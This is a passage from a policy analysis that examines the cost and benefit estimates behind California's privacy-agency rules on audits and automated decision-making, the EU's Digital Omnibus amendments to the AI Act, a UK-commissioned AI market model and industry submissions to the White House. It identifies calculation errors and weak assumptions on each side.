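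The agency's own simulation implies one lost job for every $36,000 of compliance cost, while the Common Sense Institute's estimate for human resources departments in Colorado implies one for every $67,000. An opponent of the rules could have made a stronger case about job losses by quoting the agency's simulation than by quoting a sponsored one.

### Where the $66 billion came from

The whole of the quantified benefit comes from preventing cybercrime. Behnke and colleagues calculated it in five steps:

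1. They took the losses that Californians reported to the FBI from seven kinds of cybercrime between 2016 and 2023.
2. They worked out a yearly growth rate for each crime.
3. They extended the losses to 2036 at those rates, which gave a total of $105.2 billion.
4. They multiplied by five, on the assumption that victims report only 20 percent of losses.
5. They assumed that the audits and risk assessments would prevent 12.6 percent of the result.

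So the benefit in 2036 is $105.2 billion ÷ 0.20 × 0.126, or $66.3 billion. The same calculation gives $1.5 billion for 2027. Over ten years the benefits come to $186 billion, against costs of $9.7 billion.

None of this money comes from the ADMT rules. The economists describe benefits such as less discrimination and more control over personal data, and reasonably say that most of the package's benefits can't be quantified. As a result, when the agency later narrowed the ADMT rules, the savings in compliance costs appeared in dollars, with no mention of the loss to job applicants and borrowers.

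### What the Department of Finance noticed

In a letter of 20 September 2024 about the assessment, the California Department of Finance (2024) said that it "generally concurs with the methodology", with some exceptions. Its chief economist, Somjita Mitra, had spotted several odd results:

- The agency described a $6 billion rise in state revenue as 0.3 percent, which would mean that California collects about $2 trillion a year. The correct share is 2 to 3 percent.
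- The state's output normally runs at about 16 times its tax revenue. In the forecast, the early fall in output was about 10 times the fall in revenue, but the gain in output in 2036 was 46 times the gain in revenue.
- Investment across the state, including in industries the rules don't touch, was nearly 36 percent higher by 2036.

Mitra asked the agency to explain these results and to say which industries would lose jobs. The letter doesn't mention the growth rate of cybercrime, though that is the most likely source of the last two odd results. Behnke and colleagues attribute the rebound in investment to the savings from reduced cybercrime, so if those savings are greatly overestimated, the rebound will be too.

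### The growth-rate error

Genest and Williams, of Capitol Matrix Consulting, sent their review to the Chamber on 1 November 2024, three weeks before the agency opened its formal comment period. Their main criticism concerns the second of the five steps.

Behnke and colleagues calculated a yearly growth rate by dividing the total growth over the period by the number of years, then compounded that rate to forecast future losses. This overstates growth. If a price doubles in ten years, for example, dividing 100 percent by ten gives 10 percent a year, but a price that rises 10 percent a year for ten years goes up by 159 percent. The yearly rate that doubles it is 7.2 percent.

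The faster the growth, the bigger the mistake. Reported losses from corporate data breaches in California were 6.289 times as high in 2023 as in 2016. Behnke and colleagues' formula gives

(6.289 − 1) / 8 = 66.11 percent a year.

The correct calculation is

6.289<sup>1/7</sup> − 1 = 30.04 percent a year.

The 8 in the first formula is a second, smaller mistake, since eight years of data cover only seven years of growth. It lowers the rate, so it offset a little of the first mistake. Genest and Williams corrected both, although leaving the second uncorrected would have helped their client.

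| | Agency's method | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Data breaches, growth per year | 66.11% | 30.04% |
| Data-breach losses in 2036, as a multiple of 2023 | 733 | 30 |
| Business email fraud, growth per year | 44.77% | 24.29% |
| Email-fraud losses in 2036, as a multiple of 2023 | 123 | 17 |
| Reported losses from all seven crimes in 2036 | $105.2 billion | $9.2 billion |

An official could have caught the problem without checking any formulas. After the economists adjusted for unreported crime, their forecast implied that cybercrime would cost California businesses more than $500 billion a year by 2036. Genest and Williams point out that this roughly equals the current output of the state's business and professional services sector, and that companies would surely act to reduce such large losses with or without a new rule.

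The critics also made an arithmetic error. They say that correcting the growth rates, while accepting the agency's other two assumptions, leaves a benefit of $6.7 billion in 2036, but $9.2 billion ÷ 0.20 × 0.126 is $5.8 billion. The error doesn't look slanted, since it makes the agency's rules look slightly better than they should. Still, a sponsor's arithmetic is worth rerunning even when the sponsor is right.

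### Do the rules still pay for themselves?

Genest and Williams conclude that the rules would probably be a net loss for California. The growth-rate error alone does not get them there.

The published figures are detailed enough to rebuild the forecast. If email fraud cost about $410 million in 2023 and data breaches about $75 million, the agency's growth rates reproduce the benefits it published for each year from 2027 to 2030 and its ten-year total of $186 billion. The other five crimes are too small to matter. With the corrected rates, the same starting values give ten-year benefits of about $26 billion, a seventh of the original total but still well above the $9.7 billion cost. Discounted at 7 percent, the benefits are roughly $17 billion and the cost roughly $8 billion.

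So the case for the rules depends on the two remaining assumptions, the share of losses that victims report and the share that the rules prevent. The table shows the ten-year benefit for a few values of each, with corrected growth and no discounting.

| Share of losses prevented | 20% of losses reported | 50% reported | All reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6% | $26 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
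| 5% | $10 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |

Only the top left figure is comfortably above the cost, and it uses both of the agency's assumptions. Neither assumption has much behind it.

The 20 percent reporting rate comes from an FBI finding about the victims of one ransomware gang, Hive. Behnke and colleagues applied it to all seven crimes because they had no other figure. Genest and Williams reply that ransomware made up only 1 percent of the losses in 2023, and that the FBI counted victims rather than dollars. If most unreported crimes are small, victims report far more than 20 percent of the money lost. Genest and Williams have no data on this either, but an assumption that multiplies the estimated benefit by five needs better evidence than a finding about one gang's victims.

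The 12.6 percent comes from a yearly survey of data breach costs published by IBM, which sells security services. According to Behnke and colleagues, breaches cost organisations that complied badly with existing security rules an average of $5.05 million, $560,000 above the general average. They used the difference, 12.6 percent in the survey, as a conservative estimate of what California's rules would save.

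The figure isn't conservative, because it would apply only if every covered company went from poor compliance to average compliance. Even then, the saving would be 11 percent ($560,000 out of $5.05 million). The figure also measures the cost of a data breach, but most of the losses in 2023 came from email fraud, where a criminal tricks staff into sending money. However, the survey figure leaves out any breaches that the rules would prevent altogether, so the true number could in principle be higher.

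The academic evidence doesn't settle whether audits improve security. Behnke and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Steinbart and others as showing that they do. Genest and Williams respond that the study looked at how well a company's auditors get on with its security staff and did not measure audit quality. A 2022 study by Slapničar and others found that better audits go with more mature risk management, but found no evidence that they lead to fewer successful attacks. The agency's economists quote the first finding, and the Chamber's consultants quote the second.

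Genest and Williams go too far in saying that both studies contradict the agency. The studies fail to show a saving, but that doesn't mean there isn't one. The agency's economists also interviewed practitioners, who said that audit findings often persuade executives to pay for repairs. This is plausible, though some of these practitioners conduct audits for a living and would gain from a rule that requires audits.

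### The consultants' weaker claims

Genest and Williams's check of the agency's arithmetic is sound, but their own estimates of what the agency left out are much rougher.

Genest and Williams are right that the agency undercounted labor costs, but their correction is probably too large. The agency's hourly rates covered wages but left out health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, which the two say add 30 percent or more. They calculate that including these would raise the $3.5 billion total by over $1 billion. That increase requires adding 30 percent to the whole total, including the fees of outside auditors, who already build such costs into their prices. Their only objection to those fees is that rates such as $150 an hour look low.

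They also object that the agency counted only firms with employees in California. Tens of thousands of companies elsewhere sell to Californians and would have to comply, which they think could add several billion dollars in the first year. They don't give a count of these companies. At the average of about $67,000 per covered firm, it would take around 45,000 more firms to add $3 billion. Their better argument is that some of these companies might stop selling to Californians, leaving them with less choice. But an analyst who adds out-of-state firms' costs should also add the benefit of the cybercrime those firms avoid.

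The most useful criticism of the ADMT estimate is that it mostly covers the cost of setting up notices and opt-out links. A company that lets job applicants opt out of automated screening also needs someone to read their applications, and has to answer people who ask how the software judged them. Genest and Williams list these costs but don't estimate them. They could have asked the Chamber's members how many people they expected to opt out, and the agency could have asked companies in Europe, where similar rights have existed since 2018.

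The claim about lost innovation is the weakest. It rests on a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7 percent, which would be worth about $400 billion a year to California by 2036, and on the assertion that policies stifling even a small fraction of ADMT use would cost tens of billions a year. For the loss to reach $20 billion, the rules would have to block 5 percent of everything AI is expected to add to the state's economy. Most of that gain has nothing to do with hiring or lending decisions, and no reason is given to think the fraction would be 5 percent rather than 0.05 percent.

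They also accuse the agency, not quite accurately, of ignoring innovation, which state law requires it to consider. The assessment has a section on incentives for innovation, though that section shares a single page with parts of two others.

A company that carries out a risk assessment may drop a project as a result. Genest and Williams object that the agency treated almost all losses from dropped projects as part of the baseline, because existing law already demands similar care, yet credited the rules with large savings from the changes companies would make.

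### How the cost estimate halved

The agency opened the formal comment period on 22 November 2024 and extended it to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. On 9 May it published a narrower version of the rules.

The ADMT rules changed the most. The first version covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The new one covers software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, meaning the company uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of important decisions, and dropped behavioural advertising and the training of AI systems from the ADMT rules.

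The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) puts the cost of the revised package at $4.835 billion over ten years, down from $9.725 billion. It breaks down only the new total. The August 2024 column below estimates the cost of each part by adding its first-year cost to nine years of costs at the midpoint of its range for later years. These estimates add up to almost exactly the agency's old total.

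| Part of the rules | Ten-year cost, August 2024 | Ten-year cost, final |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6.2 billion | $3.4 billion |
| ADMT | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Risk assessments | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Updates to existing rules | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |

Some of the fall in audit costs comes from easier rules. For example, auditors no longer have to explain in writing why a safeguard doesn't apply. The agency estimated that this and similar changes would cut audit hours by 25 percent, "based on the Agency's knowledge and expertise". That reduction accounts for about $1.6 billion of the $2.8 billion.

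The remaining $1.2 billion comes from phasing in the audits over three years and from a changed baseline. In 2024 the agency assumed that companies already using a recognised security framework would need 30 percent fewer hours for an audit. In 2025 it applied that reduction to every company, because state law already requires reasonable security and all businesses "should already be using" such a framework. The new baseline attributes some of the cost to existing law instead of the new rules, without reducing any company's work.

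An agency can reasonably assume that firms obey existing law, but the 12.6 percent saving comes from comparing firms that break existing rules with the average firm. The agency's revised analysis assumes that all firms already comply when it adds up the costs, yet it still counts the savings from making them comply. Genest and Williams had pointed out this inconsistency for risk assessments, and the revision extended it to the most expensive part of the package.

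The estimated cost of the ADMT rules fell by $2.1 billion entirely because the agency lowered its estimate of how many firms they cover. The first assessment put the first-year cost between $358 million and $1.4 billion, depending on the number of firms covered, and used $835 million. If the top of that range assumes that all 52,326 firms are covered, $835 million corresponds to about 31,000. The final estimate is 5,233 firms, or 10 percent of the total. The ten-year cost per covered firm hardly changed, from around $83,000 before the revision to $86,000 after it. The source for the 10 percent is, again, the agency's knowledge and expertise. If the right share were 20 percent, the ADMT rules would cost about $0.9 billion.

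A low share is plausible because the new definition exempts any company that keeps a qualified person involved. But if a trade association had submitted a 10 percent figure without survey evidence, the agency would have had good reason to give it little weight.

In 2024, the agency considered a less strict version of the ADMT rules that would have cut costs by about 20 percent, and rejected it as less effective. The revised version it later adopted cuts them by more than 80 percent. In its final statement, the agency nevertheless says that no alternative would be equally effective and less burdensome, without explaining why its view of effectiveness changed.

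Other figures don't seem to have been updated for the new rules. The final statement says that costs fall by 52 percent in the second year and are down 81 percent by the tenth. If costs never drop below the tenth-year level before then, first-year costs can be no more than about $1.6 billion, less than half the original $3.5 billion. Yet predicted first-year job losses fell only from 98,000 to 92,000.

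The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the official cost form, lists a less strict alternative at $7.8 billion, $3 billion more than the adopted rules. The agency had evidently estimated the alternative's cost against the original proposal. Anyone who used the form to compare options, as intended, would conclude that relaxing the adopted rules would make them more expensive.

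### How the benefit estimate rose

The final statement says that phasing in the audits would delay some of the benefits, and it lowers the first-year figure from $1.5 billion to $1.0 billion. But it raises the tenth-year figure from $66.3 billion to $111 billion, and the ten-year total from $186 billion to $282 billion. The agency says the later figures are higher because the reduction in cybercrime will continue to grow once the rules are fully in force.

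Most of the increase comes simply from moving the ten-year period forward by a year. The first assessment covered 2027 to 2036, and the final form covers 2028 to 2037, which drops a year with small benefits and adds one with very large benefits. With the original growth rates, the benefit in 2037 is about $103 billion, close to the agency's $111 billion. With the corrected rates, it is about $7 billion. The agency therefore almost certainly kept the growth-rate error, which became larger because it had another year to compound.

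The economic section of the final statement doesn't mention the growth rate or the consultants' memo. The agency answered comments from the first period in a separate document, Appendix A, which may include a reply on this point. Any such reply did not lead to a correction.

The simulated effects also grew. The agency now expected the rules, which cover cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, to raise California's output by $375 billion in the tenth year. That is nearly as much as the $400 billion that Genest and Williams had used as the yearly value of AI to the state's entire economy. The Department of Finance signed the final form on 4 September 2025, a year after Mitra had questioned the earlier, smaller forecast.

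If the agency had corrected the growth error, its estimated benefits would still have been well above costs, and much easier to defend than $282 billion. With its other assumptions unchanged, benefits over the ten years from 2028 would be about $32 billion, or somewhat less after allowing for the phase-in, against costs of $4.8 billion. Even if victims report half of all losses rather than a fifth, the benefits would be more than twice the costs.

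### What changed the rules

The Chamber got much of what it wanted from the narrower rules, but that doesn't show that its study persuaded anyone. Genest and Williams had said that the agency's cost estimate was too low and its benefit estimate too high, but the agency then lowered the first and raised the second. It didn't add out-of-state firms, and it didn't mention health insurance or pensions when it explained the new costs.

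In its final statement, the agency justified narrowing the ADMT rules by citing public comments that asked for a definition closer to those in other jurisdictions, and by referring to EU data protection law and Colorado's privacy act. It also said repeatedly that a change would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time", but it didn't connect this concern about burden to any dollar estimate.

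Opponents also made a political argument that did not depend on economic estimates. In its formal comment of 18 February, CalChamber (2025) said the draft rules went beyond the agency's powers and encroached on work the Legislature and the Governor were already doing on ADMT. Another commenter, in the submissions that the California Privacy Protection Agency published, complained that "The AI opportunities lost are not captured by the SRIA" and asked the agency to withdraw the rules and coordinate with Governor Gavin Newsom and the Legislature. Newsom and some legislators also pressed the agency to hold back.

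The cuts fit the political argument better than the economic one. Audits were by far the most expensive part of the package, and they still make up 71 percent of the cost. The ADMT rules, which opponents said should be left to the Governor and the Legislature, were about a quarter of the cost but were cut the most, by more than 80 percent. This evidence isn't conclusive. State law requires annual audits, so the agency had less room to trim them, and the $835 million estimate for ADMT may have helped the opponents in conversations that the file doesn't record. But nothing in the agency's explanation suggests that it would have narrowed the rules differently if the Chamber had never commissioned the memo.

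The California Privacy Protection Agency did not accept every request from business. Its *FSOR Appendix B* responds to the second round of comments. Some commenters wanted the ADMT rules to cover only fully automated systems, and the agency replied that the law contains no such limit. Others told the agency to leave the subject alone while legislators were still working on it. The agency answered that it had been given the job by law, and that it looked forward to working with the Legislature and Newsom on future policy.

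Critics on the other side thought the agency had already conceded too much. They argued that employers could escape the rules by having a person glance at each decision, as they said companies had done under New York City's law on hiring software, and that people tend to defer to the software's recommendations. The agency replied that a reviewer has to analyse the output properly, including taking the time to do so. These commenters were describing a benefit that the narrower rules would lose, but they had no figure to set against the $2.1 billion that businesses would save, because the assessment had never put a value on the ADMT rules' benefits.

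The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025. According to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance* (2025), the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that already use ADMT for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements.

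By 1 April 2028, companies have to tell the agency how many risk assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027 for each type of activity, including using ADMT for an important decision. The agency will then be able to test one of its guesses, 5,233, by counting the firms that reported an assessment of that type.

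## How EU, UK and US federal consultations on AI used the estimates

California's privacy agency had to answer every objection to its proposal in writing. EU, UK and US federal officials had looser duties to respond when they consulted on AI, so it is harder to trace how they used the industry-funded estimates.

### The EU proposes to loosen the AI Act

When the €31 billion estimate appeared in 2021, the European Commission left most of the rebuttal to CEPS, its contractor, while one official disputed the baseline in the press. By 2025 the Commission itself wanted to ease the Act. On 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. The part on the AI Act would:

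- delay the rules on high-risk AI until technical standards or guidance were ready, up to a fixed final date;
- replace companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI (the "AI literacy" duty) with a duty on governments to encourage it;
- extend some reliefs for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized;
- end the duty to register systems in high-risk fields whose makers had concluded that they weren't high-risk;
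- let the Commission's AI Office supervise many systems that national authorities would otherwise oversee.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

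That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's summary of what people had asked for. Some companies wanted a year without penalties, and others wanted a postponement of 6 to 24 months or separate dates for each industry. Nearly all the campaign groups wanted no delay. An impact assessment could have compared how much each option would cost companies and how much it would harm the people the rules would have protected in the meantime.

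The European Commission published its analysis on the same day, in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The 15 pages on the AI Act give the formula behind each saving, so anyone can check it.

| Change | Claimed saving per year | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy duty | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies × €1,000 |
| Later high-risk deadlines | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million |
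| Supervision by the AI Office | €3.7 million, for governments | 62 fewer posts × €60,000 |
| Relief for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies × €2,000 |
| Registration | €148,500 | 1,485 companies × €100 |

### Where the savings came from

The literacy duty makes up between half and three-quarters of the total, and the €1,000 figure is a guess. The Commission had surveyed members of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to meet some of the Act's requirements early, and got 44 replies. Judging by the published percentages, 36 companies answered the question about the literacy duty's annual cost. Thirteen put it at up to €10,000, ten put it higher, and thirteen gave no figure.

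The Commission reasoned that the true average would be much lower, because large companies were overrepresented and because companies train their staff anyway. Both reasons are sound, and the second is a proper deduction for the baseline, but neither justifies choosing €1,000 over €300 or €3,000. The total could also be too low, because the Commission left out companies with fewer than ten employees, which also have to comply if they use AI.

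The literacy duty had never been through an impact assessment because the Parliament and the Council added it while negotiating the Act. The first official estimate of its cost therefore came from an institution arguing for its removal.

The saving from later deadlines depends on the same survey. A company that follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications, is presumed to comply with the law. The EU's standards bodies had missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Without standards, each company has to work out what the Act requires. The Commission asked the AI Pact companies how much that would add to their costs. 20 percent expected an increase of more than 80 percent, 13.3 percent expected 50 to 80 percent, and 26.7 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent could not say.

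The Commission gives the average as 34 percent without showing the steps. The following calculation produces exactly that number:

0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 = 34

The calculation treats "more than 80 percent" as 80, takes the midpoints of the two lower bands, and counts every company that couldn't say as expecting no increase. Among the companies that gave a figure, the average is about 57 percent, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. If the Commission did calculate it this way, it made its own case look weaker, which counts in its favour.

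The sample is tiny, though. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so 15 or perhaps 30 companies answered this question, and 9 or 18 of them gave a figure. They were also forecasting their own costs for an institution that was considering whether to postpone the rules. The Commission used numbers from the companies it regulates rather than an industry study, but those companies had the same incentives as the ones that fund such studies, and the sample was smaller than many trade associations collect.

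A second problem is that the Commission lists this saving as recurring every year, even though the postponement is temporary and the extra cost exists only while the standards are missing. OIRA's accounting guidance in the United States also distinguishes temporary savings from recurring ones.

The Commission also left out some of the savings from the delay. A company that doesn't have to comply for 16 months saves the whole cost of compliance over that time, as well as the extra 34 percent. By the Commission's figures, complying with the high-risk rules for 16 months would cost companies roughly €270 million to €800 million even with standards in place.

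Some of the smaller items are also doubtful. According to the Commission, the EU has 38,000 small mid-caps, 41 percent of large companies use AI, a third of those also develop it, and about a tenth of those developers would fall under the high-risk rules. Those figures give about 520 companies, but the Commission uses 1,250, which is close to the result if the 41 percent is left out. The error amounts to about €1.5 million a year. In estimating the saving from central supervision, the Commission assumes that a post at the AI Office costs the same €60,000 a year as a post in a national ministry. The saving disappears if an EU post costs more than about €128,000.

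All these estimates became part of a much larger total. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) told the public that the measures could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, whereas the staff document says "at least" €5 billion. The total matches three years of recurring savings at €1.34 billion a year plus €1.04 billion of one-off savings. If the AI figures are included for all three years, they contribute about €0.9 billion to €1.3 billion, but that range counts a saving from later deadlines that can't last three years.

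Others then used these figures for things they didn't measure. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German AI Association cites the €5 billion as evidence of the burden the AI proposal would lift, although most of that sum comes from changes to other laws. Bonini (2025) reported in *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act* that relief for smaller firms, including simpler documentation, would save €225 million a year. The staff document puts that relief at €2.5 million. The other €222.75 million is the literacy guess, which covers all companies with more than ten employees.

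### What industry asked for

The Commission's call for evidence on the package ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and drew 512 responses. Companies and business associations sent 63 percent of them, and non-governmental organisations sent 9 percent. About 400 responses came with a paper attached. The Commission's summary details what each group wanted but doesn't discuss the evidence in the papers. The Commission names no industry study in the AI chapter. It writes that "there are no reliable calculations" of what complying with the Act costs, because most of the rules don't yet apply.

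The Commission could have tested at least one industry figure. In a 2025 brief cited by Bonefeld-Dahl, DIGITALEUROPE put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. The Commission's own figures for the high-risk rules come to between €200 million and €600 million a year, so the association's figure is 5.5 to 16.5 times as high. It may cover more than the high-risk rules, but the Commission's chapter doesn't mention the dispute.

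The gap is wider for a single small company. The Commission repeats its 2021 estimate of about €10,000 per high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Bonefeld-Dahl's figure is €320,000 to €600,000 for a company of 50 people in its first year. Much of the difference comes from the quality management system, which the Commission's estimate leaves out.

The Omnibus would have let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality system, which the Act had reserved for the smallest companies. The Commission counted about 7,000 companies that would benefit, but it put no euro value on the change and left it out of the savings, even though the quality system was the item that made the sponsored estimates famous. If the simplified system cut 10% from €193,000, the lowest set-up cost that Renda and colleagues gave for a company of 100 people, 7,000 companies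 would save a one-time total of about €135 million. The actual savings would be lower, since many of these companies already have a quality system and most have fewer than 100 people.

Bonefeld-Dahl's figures also don't fit together well. The article puts a small company's costs at up to €150,000 a year after the first year, but the German study behind the €600,000 first-year total lists €300,000 as an annual operating cost. Either the first-year total is too high or the later cost is too low.

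The article also contains evidence that doesn't rely on estimates. Employees at one of Europe's largest car companies use a platform to build about 300 small AI apps a week, and Bonefeld-Dahl warns that the Act could classify each app as a new generative AI model with its own documentation. Whether it does is a legal question that the Commission can settle with a page of guidance, which would help companies more than a better estimate of what the paperwork costs.

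### What became law

The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI built into products such as toys and medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Machinery moved out of most of the Act's high-risk rules and into its own safety regulation. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for later deadlines and for moving machinery, medical devices and radio equipment to their own sector rules. It got later deadlines, but Cooley mentions a move only for machinery.

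*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moved the law in the direction industry argued for, but its preamble explains the delay without any estimate. The legislators write that late standards and late national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Anyone could confirm that both were late by checking whether they existed. A trade association that sent only those two facts would have had as strong a case as one that sent a study.

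The estimates were also a poor guide to which savings the legislators would accept. The Parliament and the Council refused to end the registration duty, although they allowed a simpler procedure. They also kept a literacy duty on companies. The new wording, quoted in *AI literacy* by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is that companies "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff". That is softer than having to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and Cooley expects companies to have less to prove, but it isn't the repeal that the Commission estimated would save €222.75 million. The legislators therefore adopted neither the largest nor the smallest saving in the table in full.

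The saving from later deadlines will end when the deadlines arrive. If the softer literacy duty saves companies little, the lasting savings that have been estimated come to about €6 million a year, from the measures on small mid-caps and central supervision. The Commission had announced savings of €297 million to €433 million. The simplified quality system may well be worth more than all of that, but nobody has estimated its value.

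The Commission gave no figures for the harm a delay could cause. It accepted that a delay would postpone the Act's protection of fundamental rights, but called this proportionate because the alternative was a set of rules that might be unworkable or extremely expensive. It may be right, but a reader can't compare €68 million a year with an unspecified number of people turned away by untested hiring or credit systems over another 16 months.

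The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. Its *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) covers three cases in which the Commission prepared laws in a hurry. They concern corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy, and none is about AI. In all three, the Commission skipped the impact assessment because it considered the matter urgent, and the Ombudsman found that the Commission's procedural failings amounted to maladministration. In the sustainability case, the Commission's departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the draft.

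In its reply, the Commission promised to publish the evidence behind an urgent proposal within three months, in a paper with a fixed list of contents. The list at first included a summary of what stakeholders had submitted, but the Commission dropped that item when it set out the policy again in April 2026. Such a summary is the natural place for officials to record which outside studies they received, including sponsored ones, and what they made of them. The groups that had complained also wanted the papers to say what information was missing without a full assessment. That would have been useful in the Omnibus, where the missing information included the value of the quality-system relief.

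For the AI proposal, the Commission published the staff document immediately, which was better than it had promised the Ombudsman. Readers can therefore find the slip about small mid-caps and reconstruct the 34 percent figure.

### The UK's commissioned model

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on AI that put off any new law and asked existing regulators to apply five principles. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had already paid the consultancy Frontier Economics to model how regulation would affect the AI market. The consultancy's main report dates from May 2022, and its *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) contains the annexes that explain the method.

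Frontier's model shows how criticism from outside an agency can be more useful than an estimate. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had complained that the EU's assessment neglected small companies and investment. Frontier cites that complaint and tries to model those effects.

The analysis compares two versions of UK regulation, up to 2032, with a baseline in which the UK does nothing and the EU adopts the AI Act. Regulation can change AI companies' revenues by banning some products, adding compliance costs, changing how far consumers trust AI, and changing how uncertain investors feel. Companies and investors react first. Companies decide how much of the cost to pass on in prices, whether to leave the market and how much research to cut. Consumers then respond to the new prices and to the rules themselves.

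Including trust allows an estimate to show regulation raising revenue as well as lowering it, which is impossible if the estimate only adds up paperwork costs. But it still counts benefits narrowly. If a rule prevents a bank's software from wrongly refusing someone a loan, the gain to that person counts only if it leads somebody to buy more AI.

The baseline revenue comes from three numbers:

£16.7 billion × 0.60 × 0.78 = £7.8 billion

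The first is what UK businesses spent on AI in 2020. Frontier then removes 40 percent for AI that companies build themselves, and 22 percent of the rest for imports. Frontier uses the 40 percent as a share of spending, but it is the share of firms that built AI in-house. If those firms spend more on AI than others, the revenue of AI suppliers is lower than £7.8 billion. The 22 percent is also a proxy, based on imports of digital services in general.

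Frontier estimated the number of product types, because a company has to comply once for each type and not for each copy it sells. It assumed that the 1,240 small AI companies offered 2 types each, the 206 medium ones 5 and the 59 large ones 10, which makes 4,100 types in 2020.

Renda and colleagues' method of dividing spending by €170,000 per system would give more than 50,000 systems for the UK's £7.8 billion, about twelve times Frontier's count. Frontier's count is no more reliable, because its 2, 5 and 10 are round numbers that seemed to fit what it heard in interviews. In a bottom-up estimate, a twelvefold difference in the number of products affects the total far more than any dispute over hourly wages.

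Frontier's estimate of compliance costs grows quickly over time. Frontier attributes 72 percent of revenue growth to new types of product, the rest to new companies, and none to higher sales of existing products. A company that doubles its sales of one product doesn't need to comply twice, so this assumption probably makes the estimates for later years too high.

Frontier says it couldn't model how rules would affect companies outside the AI industry that build their own tools, beyond adding up their possible compliance costs, and that it measured lost revenue because it lacked the data to measure lost productivity. On balance, it thinks its estimates are likely to be too low, and it asks readers to treat the results as "indications rather than projections of future impact". The client also had an interest in the result because it was the department writing the policy, but the annexes are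 detailed enough for an opponent to rebuild the baseline and change any of these assumptions.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires ministers to publish an economic assessment of each of the four options in their consultation on training AI with copyrighted works, including leaving the law as it is. Technology companies and creative industries each have reasons to exaggerate what they stand to lose, and having to assess every option makes it harder for officials to test only the figures of the side they disagree with.

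### Washington asks what is in the way

In autumn 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public which federal laws and rules unnecessarily hold back AI. Trade groups and think tanks answered, and several of the figures they sent covered state laws, which OSTP hadn't asked about.

In the US Chamber of Commerce's reply to OSTP, Richards (2025) wrote that Colorado's AI law would cause "up to 40,000 lost jobs" and nearly $7 billion in lost output, citing the Common Sense Institute. The letter presents these figures as the law's impact, without mentioning the assumed 1 percent rise in costs behind them or the Institute's four lower estimates, the lowest of which was 328 jobs. Where it cites the study, it doesn't say who funds the Institute.

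A little further on, Richards writes that California's privacy agency had turned one line of a statute into a rule that costs businesses half a billion dollars, for things like notices and opt-outs. This figure is much better founded. The state's final estimate for the rules on automated decisions was about $450 million, so "half a billion" is only a little generous. What the letter leaves out is that the $450 million covers ten years. The average is about $45 million a year for the whole of California. (The complete package, at $4.8 billion, would have given the Chamber a much bigger number.)

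An official who compared the two estimates would quickly have seen a problem. Colorado would lose $7 billion of output in a single year, while businesses in California, whose economy is about seven times as big, would pay $45 million a year. Lost output includes knock-on effects and the Californian rules are narrower, but those differences can't plausibly explain a ratio of about 150 to 1. One of the estimates must be badly wrong, and the Californian one at least starts with a count of companies and hours.

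Richards also objects that Colorado's law judges AI by its results and not by the intentions of its user. OSTP could weigh that objection without believing the study's job numbers. The same is true of most of the letter's complaints about federal rules. Those rules were the subject of OSTP's question, but the letter gives the fewest figures on them. One of the more concrete complaints is that software companies wait 8 to 12 months for the Defense Department to approve cloud products and AI models. The Chamber also asks for narrow export controls and coordination with allies, but gives no cost estimate.

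The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that applies economics to law, made a more careful argument for holding back. In *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, it argued that a rule written early is hard to undo and may aim at the wrong problem, while a regulator who waits can write a better one. ICLE's model is a 2004 law on commercial space flight, which barred federal safety rules for passengers until 2023 unless there was a serious accident.

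The argument has force, but it depends on someone gathering information during the wait. Under the space law, operators needed a licence for each launch, had to tell passengers about the risks in writing, and had to disclose their safety records. Some of the state AI rules that ICLE and the Chamber oppose would produce this sort of information. California, for example, requires companies to report how many risk assessments they have done. Waiting is also less attractive when the harm is as hard to undo as the rule.

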